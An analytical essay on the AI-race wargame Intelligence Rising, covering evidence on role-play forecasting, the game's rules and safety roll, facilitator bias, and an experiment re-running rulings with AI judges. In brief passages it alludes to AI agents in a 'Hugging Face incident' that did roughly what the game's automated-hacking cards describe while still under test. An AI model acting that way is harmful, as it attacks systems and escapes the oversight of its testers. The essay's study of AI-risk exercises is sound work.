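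In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one conflict in which the parties did not interact and added three new ones. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) then tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They asked 103 organisational behaviour students and 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, to think through how each party would see the situation before forecasting its decision.

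| Share of correct forecasts | Green 2002 (6 conflicts) | Green 2005 (8 conflicts) | Green and Armstrong 2011 (9 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 31% | not given |
| Other person's shoes, novices | not tested | not tested | 33% |
| Other person's shoes, experts | not tested | not tested | 31% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% | not given |
| Interacting role-players | 64% | 62% | 60% |

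Acting out the conflict roughly doubled the share of correct forecasts, which few people expect. Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to estimate each method's accuracy, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for novices playing roles.

The three sets of figures are not independent. The 2005 results include five of the conflicts from 2002, and four of the original six came from Armstrong's earlier research. Eight or nine conflicts is also a small sample, as Green acknowledges. For most of the conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of possible outcomes after the conflict was over.

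The advantage of role-play also varied between conflicts. The one most like a standoff between great powers was a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria moved towards war over a dam on the Euphrates. Nine of ten role-plays predicted the outcome correctly, but so did six of eight game theorists and half of the people using unaided judgement. The game theorists' poor results elsewhere aren't evidence against formal models of an AI race, because Green found no sign that they had built models to make their forecasts.

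The larger problem for premise 2 is that the studies counted a role-play group's forecast as correct if its decision matched the real one, whether or not anyone in the group understood why. Green did not test whether the players ended up understanding the conflict better than the people who had read about it. Those readers had received a description of the conflict but no explanation of the incentives behind it. A fair test of premise 2 would compare players with people who spent the same four hours on a good lecture and discussion about AI races.

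The studies give reason to expect that players will understand rivals somewhat better, though an official might get much of the same benefit by reading an account of other people's games. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, adds that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent, which is hard to arrange when Europeans and Americans play the Chinese government.

### How a role can bias the player

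Taking a role can also distort a player's judgement. In a 1995 experiment that Green describes, Linda Babcock and colleagues told half the participants that they would act for the complainant in a legal dispute and the other half that they would act for the defendant. Everyone then read the same case material and estimated a fair judgement. Each side interpreted the material in its own favour, and their estimates diverged.

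In an AI race game, the same bias could help or harm. A player on the US team may come to see each American step as reasonable and each Chinese step as threatening. If the player later notices that the China team felt the same way in reverse, they learn something that would be hard to convey in a lecture. If not, they may go home more suspicious of China because of moves that other participants invented. Avin and colleagues conclude from Babcock's result that role-play benefits from larger and more varied groups. A varied group adds viewpoints, but each player still sees the game from one side until someone gets the players to compare their experiences.

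### Learning from experience

Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify Intelligence Rising as a game for experiential learning, which means learning by doing something and then reflecting on it. In educational theorist David Kolb's 1984 account, a learner has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general idea from it and tries that idea in a new situation.

If a company team hides its research and a rival discovers and attacks the project, the players could draw several general lessons. They might conclude that secrecy provokes attacks, or that they should have spent more on cyber defence. They can test their conclusion once or twice in later turns, but the most important test is a real decision after the workshop.

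The debrief is meant to steer players towards a sound conclusion. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, it starts as soon as play ends. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players judge how well they met their role's goals. They then discuss the final state of the world and what surprised them, and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues consider the debrief crucial for helping players retain the lessons and for exposing the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. In every debrief, they also pointed out that the game deliberately sped up AI progress.

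Players also explain their reasons in the debrief. *Thumb on the scale* cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who thinks a common cause of failure in wargames is treating the players' decisions as the main product, when the reasoning behind them is more worth keeping. The reasoning matters for teaching too. A US team that uncovers a secret Tencent project learns what Tencent did, but only the Tencent players can explain that they hid it because they expected an attack.

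*Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (2024; published in a safety journal in 2025), by Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues, reports a survey of 16 researchers and professionals who specialize in crisis exercises. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds to seek a consensus. The experts named 40 features of discussion-based exercises in the first round and had reached consensus on 29 after two more. They agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debrief were critical, but disagreed about how active facilitators should be and how much say an exercise's sponsor should have.

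These are the opinions of people who design, run and study exercises. Wallace and colleagues surveyed them partly because exercise design is difficult to test experimentally. The survey is a good guide to professional practice, but it can't measure how much a debrief adds to what players learn.

The experts also agreed that fidelity, or how closely an exercise resembles the real situation, was not essential. A hospital team can practise sharing information in a made-up flood, because the skill is the same in a real one. But when an AI race game teaches about an incentive, its payoffs have to be accurate, even if the other details of the scenario are crude.

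### Can the people who learn the lesson act on it?

Some of the people who run the game question Premise 5. After four years of facilitating, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that meaningful change in how people develop and govern AI takes more than information and lobbying, and that changing the underlying incentives is crucial. Their sessions support this conclusion. Players on company teams spent a lot of time persuading others that safety mattered, then often cut corners near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the option to wait, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

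How far this undermines the workshops depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. Explaining the payoffs to both governments won't get them out of a prisoner's dilemma, but it can help with a coordination problem if each government also learns that the other has understood. A workshop in Washington where Americans play China can't provide that, because nobody in Beijing learns anything from it.

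However, information can change incentives. Governments act on the danger they perceive, and in RAND's two-country model, a large enough danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Making the risk feel real could therefore do more to slow a race than explaining the game theory, if both sides come to share an accurate estimate of the danger.

One direct reply to the facilitators' conclusion is that some of the people in the room can change the incentives. A legislator who understands the race can vote for penalties, inspections or a common limit on computing power, any of which could alter what a company gains by cutting safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly urge people in AI governance to work out what influences the most powerful actors, and they recommend binding agreements backed by technical verification. On this view, the workshop should teach people which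 rules would let companies be cautious without putting themselves at a disadvantage, since a general appeal to be careful would not change the race.

The reply works best for lawmakers and regulators dealing with companies in their own country. They can't bind a foreign government without an agreement, and a chief executive who slows down alone may fall behind competitors. Much of the audience CSER names has even less power. Policy teams advise the people who decide, and most students will wait years before they have any influence, so what they learn can affect decisions only through people who never played.

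Decision-makers can ignore the findings of a role-play exercise. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool*, high-ranking American officers used role-play during the Vietnam War to test the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. The exercise indicated that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored this result.

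Decision-makers may also ignore the results of a game they played themselves. Green describes the case of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state-owned generator in 1999. Its executives played the managers of the rival companies in a series of simulated trading sessions. They had the authority to act on the results, but disregarded them because they clashed so badly with their own ideas of how the market should and would work. The market then behaved much as it had in the role-play, "to our cost", as one of the company's general managers later admitted. Both this story and the previous one come from advocates of role-play, who had little reason to collect cases in which leaders were right to ignore a game.

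## How Intelligence Rising works: the technology tree and the turn

Some of the rules of Intelligence Rising closely match the theory of AI races. Others are there so that players can simulate a decade in an afternoon, and a few push players towards racing for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### From free-form play to fixed rules

In July 2017 Shahar Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, and role-played the future of AI with two of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to CSER, the role-play "did not end well". Avin also surveyed ways of studying the future of AI in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, which singled out role-play as an important one. Avin went on to develop Intelligence Rising.

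For two years Avin and a few colleagues ran the game without fixed rules. Players chose their own roles, from generals and technology executives to campaigners and UN officials, and could attempt anything they had time for. Avin's team asked them to be realistic but not timid, and to make about one action in ten something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. In one game in Cambridge, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, and 10,000 people about to move to a Chinese city on Mars. Someone had also built AGI, and estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

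Free-form games varied too much for anyone to find patterns in them, and their results depended heavily on the facilitator's worldview. In September 2019, a larger group therefore spent five days at the Oxford institute designing a structured version. It had eight roles: the president and the defence chief of each country, and the chief executive and the AI lab head at both Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent.

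The group met again in February 2020. The pandemic then forced the game online, and testing of the online version began that April. It ran on Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and it introduced victory conditions, ways for everyone to lose together, and a much simpler technology tree. When in-person games resumed in 2022, players still read the online materials on laptops and phones. All 43 sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed used this version, with small variations.

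In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on research on governing the most advanced AI. Government players had often struggled to think of inventive policies, so a ready-made chart of options could change how those teams play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their analysis, so their findings describe the older rules.

A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the game since 2022 and took ownership of its materials in 2024. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game and a free-form game for large groups. In March 2025, Axios described a shortened session of about three hours, with teams representing companies "like OpenAI or DeepSeek" and, optionally, Google or another company.

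*Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, describes a sister game that the charity and Google DeepMind designed to explore what AI may do to science. The two organisations and a British government research agency presented it to a festival audience in June 2026, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026). The game is about how funders, universities, policymakers and companies work together, so it doesn't replace a game about a race.

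### What happens in a turn

The standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two run the governments of the United States and China. The others run an American company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. A turn covers two years and takes about half an hour. According to the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a game has four to six turns.

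Players start by talking within their teams and negotiating with the others. They can offer money, share research, make threats or draft a treaty. Each team then commits to two policy actions and decides what its researchers will work on.

A policy action can be anything the team can plausibly attempt, such as opening a research centre abroad, blockading Taiwan or passing a law on AI products. At least one of a team's two actions must be public. Having only two actions forces players to prioritise. An American president who uses one on re-election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI safety. Real governments also have limited attention, but they can do far more than two things in two years, so the rule probably exaggerates how easily other business crowds out AI.

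Research has its own resource, called talent, which represents researchers, data and computing power together. Teams have to assign all of their talent every turn, either to basic research or to products and capabilities, and they may keep the assignment secret. A company that wants to slow down therefore has to move talent from advancing AI to safety work or products.

The facilitator then works out all the results at once. Because each team chose without seeing the others' orders, players face the same uncertainty as the developers in formal models of a race. Many results depend on six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the first structured version, each unit of talent on a research project gave the team one die. If a project needs one success, one die gives it a 33% chance, three dice give 70% and six give 91%. A team with more talent to assign has better odds but is never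 certain to succeed, and each additional die adds less than the one before.

Four scores record what a team can do outside the laboratory:

- **Hard power** pays for military action.
- **Soft power** helps a team attract researchers, shape public opinion and pass laws.
- **Cyber power** is for hacking other teams and for keeping them out.
- **Budget** can buy talent or strengthen the other three.

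These scores make secrecy risky as well as useful. A secret project gives rivals less time to react, but a rival may steal it if its cyber defences are weak. Two teams can pool their cyber power for defence and still lose the roll. The scores also let the facilitator treat countries differently. When the American government tries to nationalise a company, it may have to pass an extra check representing opposition in Congress, or win a soft power contest that stands for a court challenge.

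A team can win by safely developing AGI or the other kind of RTAI in the game. It can also win by keeping one of its four scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. This gives everyone else one turn to stop it, so players learn why a rival might attack a leader who has not attacked anyone. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

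Under these conditions, a government that keeps the peace for ten years and prevents anyone from building RTAI does not win, though many real governments would be very happy with that result. Players who race may therefore be responding to the incentives of AI competition, or they may just want to win the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. Real competition over AI is less zero-sum, because rival countries can benefit from the same medicine or software.

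### Shared harms, elections and broken treaties

New AI products reward the team that makes them, but they can also raise "concerns", the game's term for harmful side effects such as unemployment or disinformation. If nobody spends an action dealing with a concern, it can lower global stability for everyone. This is a simple version of the externality in economic models of the race. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

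The designers also state that they designed the game so that, by default, companies race ahead and create concerns for governments to deal with. Players can learn how it feels to be a government in that position and which responses come too late. They can't learn from a session that real governments lag behind AI companies, because the designers had already assumed it.

The American team, unlike China's, faces an election every second turn, or every four years. The facilitator rolls a die for the result, taking account of unemployment, the state of the economy and foreign interference. The American players may then have to act as a president from the other party who has little interest in their predecessor's agreements. Other countries' teams learn that an American promise may last only four years.

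An optional rule covers treaties. After the teams sign an agreement to slow down or to build RTAI together, the facilitator secretly asks each team whether it will comply or defect. The facilitator also tells them how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much work they put into verification. A team that skipped the tedious negotiations over inspections learns at this point how much easier that made cheating. The rule creates either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem, depending on how dangerous the players think RTAI is.

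The facilitator can also announce that someone outside the game has made a breakthrough. An agreement among the four teams therefore doesn't guarantee that AI stops advancing, and a team that has promised to wait has to worry about people it can't negotiate with.

### The technology tree

In the first structured version, the tree had many technologies arranged from left to right. Researching one unlocked products and capabilities that changed a team's scores. Avin and colleagues found that the growing number of options overwhelmed players. Some chose at random, some took the first project that seemed good enough, and others headed straight for a distant technology. The designers thought this difficulty in choosing might reflect a real problem in managing AI research, but it also took up time that players could have spent on strategy.

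The later tree has two lanes and four levels. One lane covers AI that understands language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

The slides show three cards from level 1 of the language lane. A research paper called General Language Model gives its developer one more unit of talent. This lets a lead grow, because a discovery attracts researchers who make the team's next discovery more likely. A product called Prompt Continuation adds one to the budget, and a capability called Automated Propaganda adds one to soft power. These two cards give a company or government a reason to keep paying for research long before RTAI is within reach. Other capabilities in the tree include autonomous weapons, automated discovery of security flaws, and a cyber weapon that operates on its own.

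At level 4, basic research leads to two forms of RTAI. One is AGI, which the game defines as a single system that acts on its own goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of specialised systems that could together do everything an AGI could, with no single agent in charge. The concept comes from a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler. Building either one wins the game if it is safe, but everyone loses if it is unsafe. Including both teaches players that they can choose what kind of advanced AI to build as well as when.

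### Safety research and the final roll

The tree also includes safety technologies, which a team develops with the same talent dice it could use to reach the next level of capability. This makes the trade-off between speed and caution easy to see, but may exaggerate it, since real safety work doesn't always slow a developer down.

Safety work benefits others besides the team that does it, so companies also have a reason to let somebody else pay for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw company players urge governments to fund it for this reason. But a team that relies on others' work takes a risk, because rivals may keep their findings secret, or the team may not be able to adapt a method designed for another system in time.

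When a team is ready to deploy RTAI, the facilitator gives it a chance to wait and then rolls to determine whether the system is safe. Facilitators have differed in how they set the odds. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly. If two teams each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that both systems are safe is 64%, and a third such team would lower it to 51%. The facilitator usually rolls even when everyone obeys a treaty, because the designers don't assume that anyone knows how to guarantee that RTAI is safe.

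Rolling a die in front of the players who took the risk makes it hard for them to dismiss a 20% chance of catastrophe. But the roll simplifies the danger. Real developers don't know the odds, and they may disagree about them by a factor of ten or more. The roll also limits the risk of losing control to the moment of deployment, but the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident were still taking a test.

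### A late turn with numbers

The following turn is invented, including the safety roll and all the scores, but it uses the game's rule that a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die is a success.

Alphabet has six dice and needs one success on capability to finish an AGI, which it will deploy immediately. A roll of a ten-sided die then determines whether the AGI is safe. With the safety research already done, a roll of 1 to 4 is safe. Each success on a safety die adds one more safe number, up to 9, and a 10 always means disaster. Alphabet gives its own safe AGI a score of 100, a safe AGI from Tencent 50, and a disaster 0.

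Suppose Alphabet puts four dice on capability and two on safety, and each die succeeds a third of the time. Alphabet finishes the AGI if at least one capability die succeeds, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%. Each successful safety die adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the AGI is safe, so two dice raise that chance from 40% to about 47% on average. Overall, Alphabet has a 37% chance of a safe AGI, a 43% chance of causing a disaster and a 20% chance of not finishing this turn.

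How much Alphabet loses by finishing nothing depends on Tencent. If no rival is close, Alphabet can use later turns to make nine of the ten numbers safe, so waiting is worth 90. If Tencent has a secret project that will produce an AGI before Alphabet can roll again, with only three of the ten numbers safe, waiting is worth 15, because there is a 30% chance of an outcome that Alphabet scores at 50.

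| Dice on capability / safety | Chance of finishing | Chance that a finished AGI is safe | Expected score, no rival | Expected score, secret rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 6 | 0% | – | **90.0** | 15.0 |
| 1 / 5 | 33% | 57% | 78.9 | 28.9 |
| 2 / 4 | 56% | 53% | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| 3 / 3 | 70% | 50% | 61.9 | 39.6 |
| 4 / 2 | 80% | 47% | 55.2 | **40.4** |
| 5 / 1 | 87% | 43% | 49.5 | 39.6 |
| 6 / 0 | 91% | 40% | 44.4 | 37.8 |

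Without a rival, Alphabet should put every die on safety. With Tencent about to finish, that becomes the worst choice in the table and the best is to put four dice on capability, even though Alphabet's technology hasn't changed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests the same pattern for a race that unfolds over time, in which pausing makes sense until extra safety is worth less than getting ahead of the opponent.

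The overall chance of disaster is 10% if Alphabet waits without a rival and 57% if it races against Tencent. But if Alphabet waits while Tencent finishes, the chance is 70%. Alphabet's players could therefore correctly argue that racing is safer. Tencent's players may have started their secret project because they expected Alphabet to reason this way.

In the game, Alphabet has to guess whether Tencent has a secret research project. If it puts the probability at p, waiting is worth 90 − 75p. Alphabet's most cautious attempt, with one die on capability, produces a safe AGI 57% of the time that it finishes. So Alphabet should wait as long as waiting is worth more than about 57, which is when p is below 44%. At p = 60%, its best choice is to put two dice on capability. The practical argument for spending a policy action on verification is that inspections that lowered the estimate to 30% would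 make Alphabet put all six dice back on safety, even if they hadn't ruled out a secret project.

Alphabet's choice also depends on how much it values a safe AGI built by Tencent. Against the secret project, it would put five dice on capability if it considered Tencent's AGI worthless, and three if it considered it just as good as its own. Players in a real session argue about this for a few minutes rather than calculating it, and the other teams may be lying to them.

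### How well the tree has aged

The designers sped up AI progress in the game partly so that players would leave thinking real progress might be faster than they had expected. A short timeline also kept the politics familiar, because players would struggle to portray an American president in 2070 convincingly.

The designers say the faster pace proved surprisingly accurate up to 2024. This was partly because the usual forecasts were too slow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated progress on every AI benchmark and measure of computing power due to be checked in 2024 or 2025. The designers had not specifically predicted ChatGPT, but the game included a sudden boom in AI products.

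This is the designers' assessment of their own work, and they don't compare each card with dated events. Some of the early cards were also easy to get right. Language models that could continue a prompt already existed when the designers simplified the tree in 2020.

The middle of the tree is a better test, and it looks accurate at the end of 2026. DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026) describes steady gains in coding, mathematics, science and long tasks. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did roughly what the cards for automated hacking describe. The reinforcement learning lane corresponds to real work at Google DeepMind, whose researchers progressed from Atari games to Go and StarCraft. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, report that the company is now working with game developers on new kinds of play.

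The division into two lanes is more outdated. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the resulting agents write software and operate computers. A player who treats language and action as separate lines of research would misunderstand how today's leading systems work.

The choice to model talent also suited its time. In 2019 top researchers were concentrated at DeepMind, and the designers expected them to attract others. Computing power has since become at least as important in deciding who can compete. The designers added a separate mechanism for it after a participant asked for one. This was a useful correction because a government can block a shipment of chips more easily than it can stop a researcher from changing jobs.

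Nobody has built RTAI yet, so the top of the tree remains untested. The pace of the first levels is weak evidence of how long the last one will take, and no evidence of whether a safety roll with odds of four, six or nine in ten is realistic. The lesson about underinvestment depends most on these assumptions, as the invented turn shows. A few more safe numbers on the die can change a team's best choice.

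### What the cast and rules leave out

The designers chose Microsoft as a company team mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. This gave one team both the money and the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead grown from start-ups into leading developers that decide for themselves what to release, while larger companies supply capital and computing power. A newer cast corrects part of this by making OpenAI or DeepSeek a team. A four-team game still has only one American company, so its players don't experience the competition between laboratories in the same country, which creates much of the pressure to release models early.

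Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a more serious gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game has trouble representing companies that promote them, such as Meta and the French firm Mistral AI. This gap has become more important since they wrote. DGA Group reports a surge in Chinese open-weight models following DeepSeek's success and contrasts China's focus on efficiency and wide use with America's expensive frontier systems.

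Teams in the game can publish their research, and rivals can build on it. But the rules treat a lead mainly as something to protect from theft, whereas an open-weight developer gives its model away to win users and weaken competitors. A lead is worth less if others can soon download a similar model, so companies have less reason to take risks to get one. However, four teams can't enforce a treaty on a model that thousands of people already have on their own computers.

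Company teams can also agree to slow down without asking whether that is legal. Competition law in the United States restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a shared concern for safety doesn't automatically exempt them. The game has a check for the legal obstacles to nationalising a company but no standard check for whether a slowdown agreement is legal, though a facilitator could improvise one. As a result, players may blame a failed slowdown entirely on mistrust. In reality, the companies' lawyers might object before anyone could cheat, and the companies would need the government's help to make the agreement even if they were all willing to keep it.

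## Teams, roles and the facilitator's rulings

A player who leaves Intelligence Rising convinced that rivals will always cheat may have learned this from the other players, the rules or the facilitator. The source matters because the players' choices are evidence, though weak, of how people behave in a race, while the rules and rulings mostly reflect what the designers and facilitators already believed.

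### What teams add

Most teams have two or three members, who have to persuade each other before they can act. In the first structured version, each team combined two jobs, such as a company's chief executive and the head of its AI lab. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 study by Cyert, March and Starbuck, in which people with identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. Putting two jobs on one team brings that kind of disagreement into the open.

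Teams playing the American government commonly ask a company team to build autonomous weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the company team discusses the request and sometimes refuses, but in quite a few games it agrees in return for resources. Arguing over such a deal may help players see why a real company would accept one. The facilitators also noticed that players came up with more creative actions when they met in person, and attributed this to debate between teammates.

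Teams also have to negotiate under time pressure. Races between the two governments often end in last-minute talks, and these usually fail to produce a deal that satisfies both. Players can learn from this that an agreement takes years of preparation. But the designers chose the half-hour turn, and real negotiators have months and large staffs, so a failure in the game is weak evidence about whether a real treaty is possible.

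Partial knowledge of rivals is probably the most valuable thing team play adds. Readers of a scenario usually see both sides' plans, but a team knows only what the others disclose and what it manages to steal, and the facilitator resolves secret actions in private. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players were often shocked late in the game to find that a rival had stolen their research. In the invented turn described earlier, Alphabet's best choice depended on how likely it thought a secret Tencent project was. A lecturer can explain that calculation, but players have to make the guess themselves and deal with the consequences.

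### Western players in Chinese roles

Of the 35 in-person sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe, one in Singapore and none in China. The players, mostly Europeans and Americans, were much more comfortable portraying Western leaders than Chinese ones.

The facilitators also doubt that confident portrayals are accurate. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. If that is hard for someone who has followed American politics for decades, playing a Chinese defence minister convincingly is likely to be much harder.

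The Chinese government and Chinese company teams repeatedly behaved almost as a single team. Their players sat at the same table and planned together without being told to, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. This may reflect a sound understanding of how Chinese companies relate to the state, or a stereotype that Western players share. More sessions with similar players won't settle the question, because the same stereotype would produce the same behaviour.

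Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab does. The designers wrote briefing sheets for these company roles, and a good facilitator can fill in the basics during play. A facilitator who does this both teaches players what a lab head can do and rules on whether their actions succeed.

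Players may not realise how little they know. Downes-Martin (2019), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, draws on Kruger and Dunning's finding that people with little skill at a task tend to overrate themselves. Downes-Martin recommends spreading experts across the teams and labelling each move with the team's level of credible expertise, since a game is too short for players to become experts by teaching one another. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator could note beside a Chinese team's decision that none of its players had worked on China.

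When players portray a rival country poorly, the lesson about underinvesting in safety suffers less than the lesson about how rivals behave. A Western player in a Chinese role faces the same dice and victory conditions as a Chinese player would, and can feel the same pressure to cut corners. But an official who practises predicting Beijing's reactions by playing against colleagues from Washington mainly learns to predict those colleagues.

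### Four ways to decide what happens

Once the teams have committed to their orders, someone has to decide what the orders achieve. The Prussians tried to write fixed rules for calculating the results of battles. As wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, methods that gave more room to the game director's judgement became more popular, according to Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*. One reason was that the rules were too slow for realistic operations. Wargamers still use both approaches, along with two compromises:

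- **Rigid adjudication:** the result follows from fixed rules and data.
- **Free adjudication:** the adjudicator decides from professional judgement and experience.
- **Semi-rigid adjudication:** the rules give a result, which the adjudicator may adjust or overrule.
- **A panel:** several people each estimate an action's chance of success, and the median estimate sets the odds for a die roll.

Tom Mouat, a specialist in matrix games, recommends that panel members make their estimates independently and reveal them simultaneously. Suppose China blockades Taiwan in a game, and four panellists put the blockade's chance of success at 20%, 40%, 50% and 90%. The median is 45%, and it would stay the same if the highest estimate were 60% instead of 90%. Mouat also records the spread, because wide disagreement is itself worth knowing about.

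Intelligence Rising mixes the first three methods. Research is close to rigid, since the dice decide whether a project succeeds. American elections are semi-rigid, because the facilitator considers unemployment and other events as well as the roll. Facilitators resolve most policy actions by free judgement, though they may call for a contest between two teams' scores. Because these actions make up most of the decisions in the game, its stories rely on the facilitators' background knowledge, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge.

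### The facilitator as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame because they decide how moves turn out, and so control the situation everyone else responds to. He argues that wargamers are therefore wrong to treat them as impartial controllers.

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decides what most policy actions achieve, can announce a breakthrough by someone outside the game, sets the odds that RTAI is safe and narrates the ending. This gives the facilitator much more influence than any team. In the Paris session, the facilitator ruled that an American ban on chip exports had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, so players saw export controls backfire. Another facilitator could have ruled that the ban had brought China to the negotiating table, and players would have seen the same move succeed.

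Downes-Martin's criticism is mainly about games that explore novel problems, for which there is little experience or data. The usual methods are more reliable for teaching officers about situations their profession already understands well. Intelligence Rising is a teaching game, but nobody has experience of a race to RTAI, so its facilitators can't claim the authority of an instructor who has studied hundreds of real battles.

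Some games assign the rulings to a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that this helps when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Members of a white cell can still have strong views, though.

### An experiment with fixed dice

In *Thumb on the scale*, Daniel Epstein measured how much rulings change when only the adjudicator or the method changes. Epstein took 378 scripted actions from nine games about the Hugging Face incident and had AI judges rule on them again, keeping every die roll the same.

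For each action, the player states a chance of success and lists arguments for and against. Under the rigid rules, a stated chance of 60% becomes a target of 9 on a 20-sided die, because 12 of the 20 faces show 9 or more. Each argument for the action adds 1 to the roll and each argument against subtracts 1, up to a total of 3 either way. In one case, a player claimed 60% and rolled a 10 with a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the same roll failed.

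Epstein then ran the same judges a second time on the same actions. The table gives the share of results that changed between runs.

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In this experiment, both judges were far less consistent when they had no rulebook number to start from. Replacing one judge with the other changed 7.7% of results under semi-rigid rules and 17.5% under free judgement. That is only about 3 percentage points more than the judges' own inconsistency would produce, and nine games are too few to be sure the difference is real.

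A panel of four AI models from different developers reached a different result from the rigid rules on 40 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes therefore rose by only eight, from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only whether a facilitator was too generous overall would have missed most of these changes.

The panel also gave no useful warning of doubtful cases. Its members disagreed about as much on the rulings that differed from the rules as on those that didn't, and none ever used the option to report uncertainty. Epstein didn't run the panel twice, so the experiment can't show whether a panel is more consistent than a single judge.

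### What the experiment implies for human facilitators

The experiment had no human adjudicators, so its percentages don't apply to the people who run Intelligence Rising. Human facilitators might be more consistent because they know the whole game, while the AI judges saw only the background, the action, the available resources and their own earlier rulings. But facilitators also get tired, hear players plead their case and may want the story to reach a good ending. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI judges' decisions, which would provide a first comparison.

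Semi-rigid rules would probably make human facilitators more consistent too, because a number from a rulebook leaves anyone less room to vary, but the size of the effect could be very different. A five-turn game of Intelligence Rising has up to 40 policy actions. If its facilitator were as inconsistent as the AI judges were under free judgement, five or six of those actions would turn out differently on a second run, compared with one or two under semi-rigid rules. In a live game, each change could also affect what players did next, which could not happen with Epstein's fixed script.

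Consistent rulings can also be inaccurate. Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, and a facilitator who always rules that export controls lead to war would score perfectly on a test of consistency. Rigid rules have the same weakness. In Epstein's exercise, players gave their actions an average chance of success of 58.5%, but the rules raised it to 74.3%, partly because they consistently rewarded players for listing more favourable arguments, adding 5 percentage points for each additional one.

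The experiment's method for checking how well a game supports a conclusion is the part that transfers best to human games. Epstein counted the rulings behind each of the exercise's published findings. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents resumes its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings across the nine games, and how often it appeared changed on every rerun. Another, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every judge's first run and dropped to eight games in only one rerun.

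By this measure, the ending is the least reliable part of an Intelligence Rising session. Whether humanity survives usually depends on one ruling about the odds and one roll for each team that deploys RTAI. Players' habits across dozens of decisions, such as keeping their research secret, depend much less on any one ruling.

Epstein has a commercial interest in the subject as the founder of the Long Game Project, the consultancy that built the exercise. The experiment also covers only one scenario. Neither point affects the arithmetic, but both are reasons for someone else to repeat the test on another game.

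### Conclusions that the design supplies

An assumption in the rules affects every game, unlike a facilitator's ruling, which affects only one. The designers of Intelligence Rising assumed that companies race ahead unless governments act early. One of the five lessons they want decision-makers to learn is that governments keep falling behind, but treating this as a finding from the game would be circular because the game was built on that assumption.

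Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that most teams behaved dishonestly, signing agreements in public and breaking them in secret. They remark that this is to be expected in a zero-sum game, which theirs implicitly is. We can therefore learn little from the players' lies about how governments would behave if both sides stood to gain from a deal.

The facilitators report that complete nationalisation of AI companies was rarer in the United States than in China, and that China was generally more successful at coordinating safe development because its companies were easier to nationalise. But facilitators made the American team pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts. These checks may well be realistic, but they help to produce the result, so the games aren't independent evidence for it.

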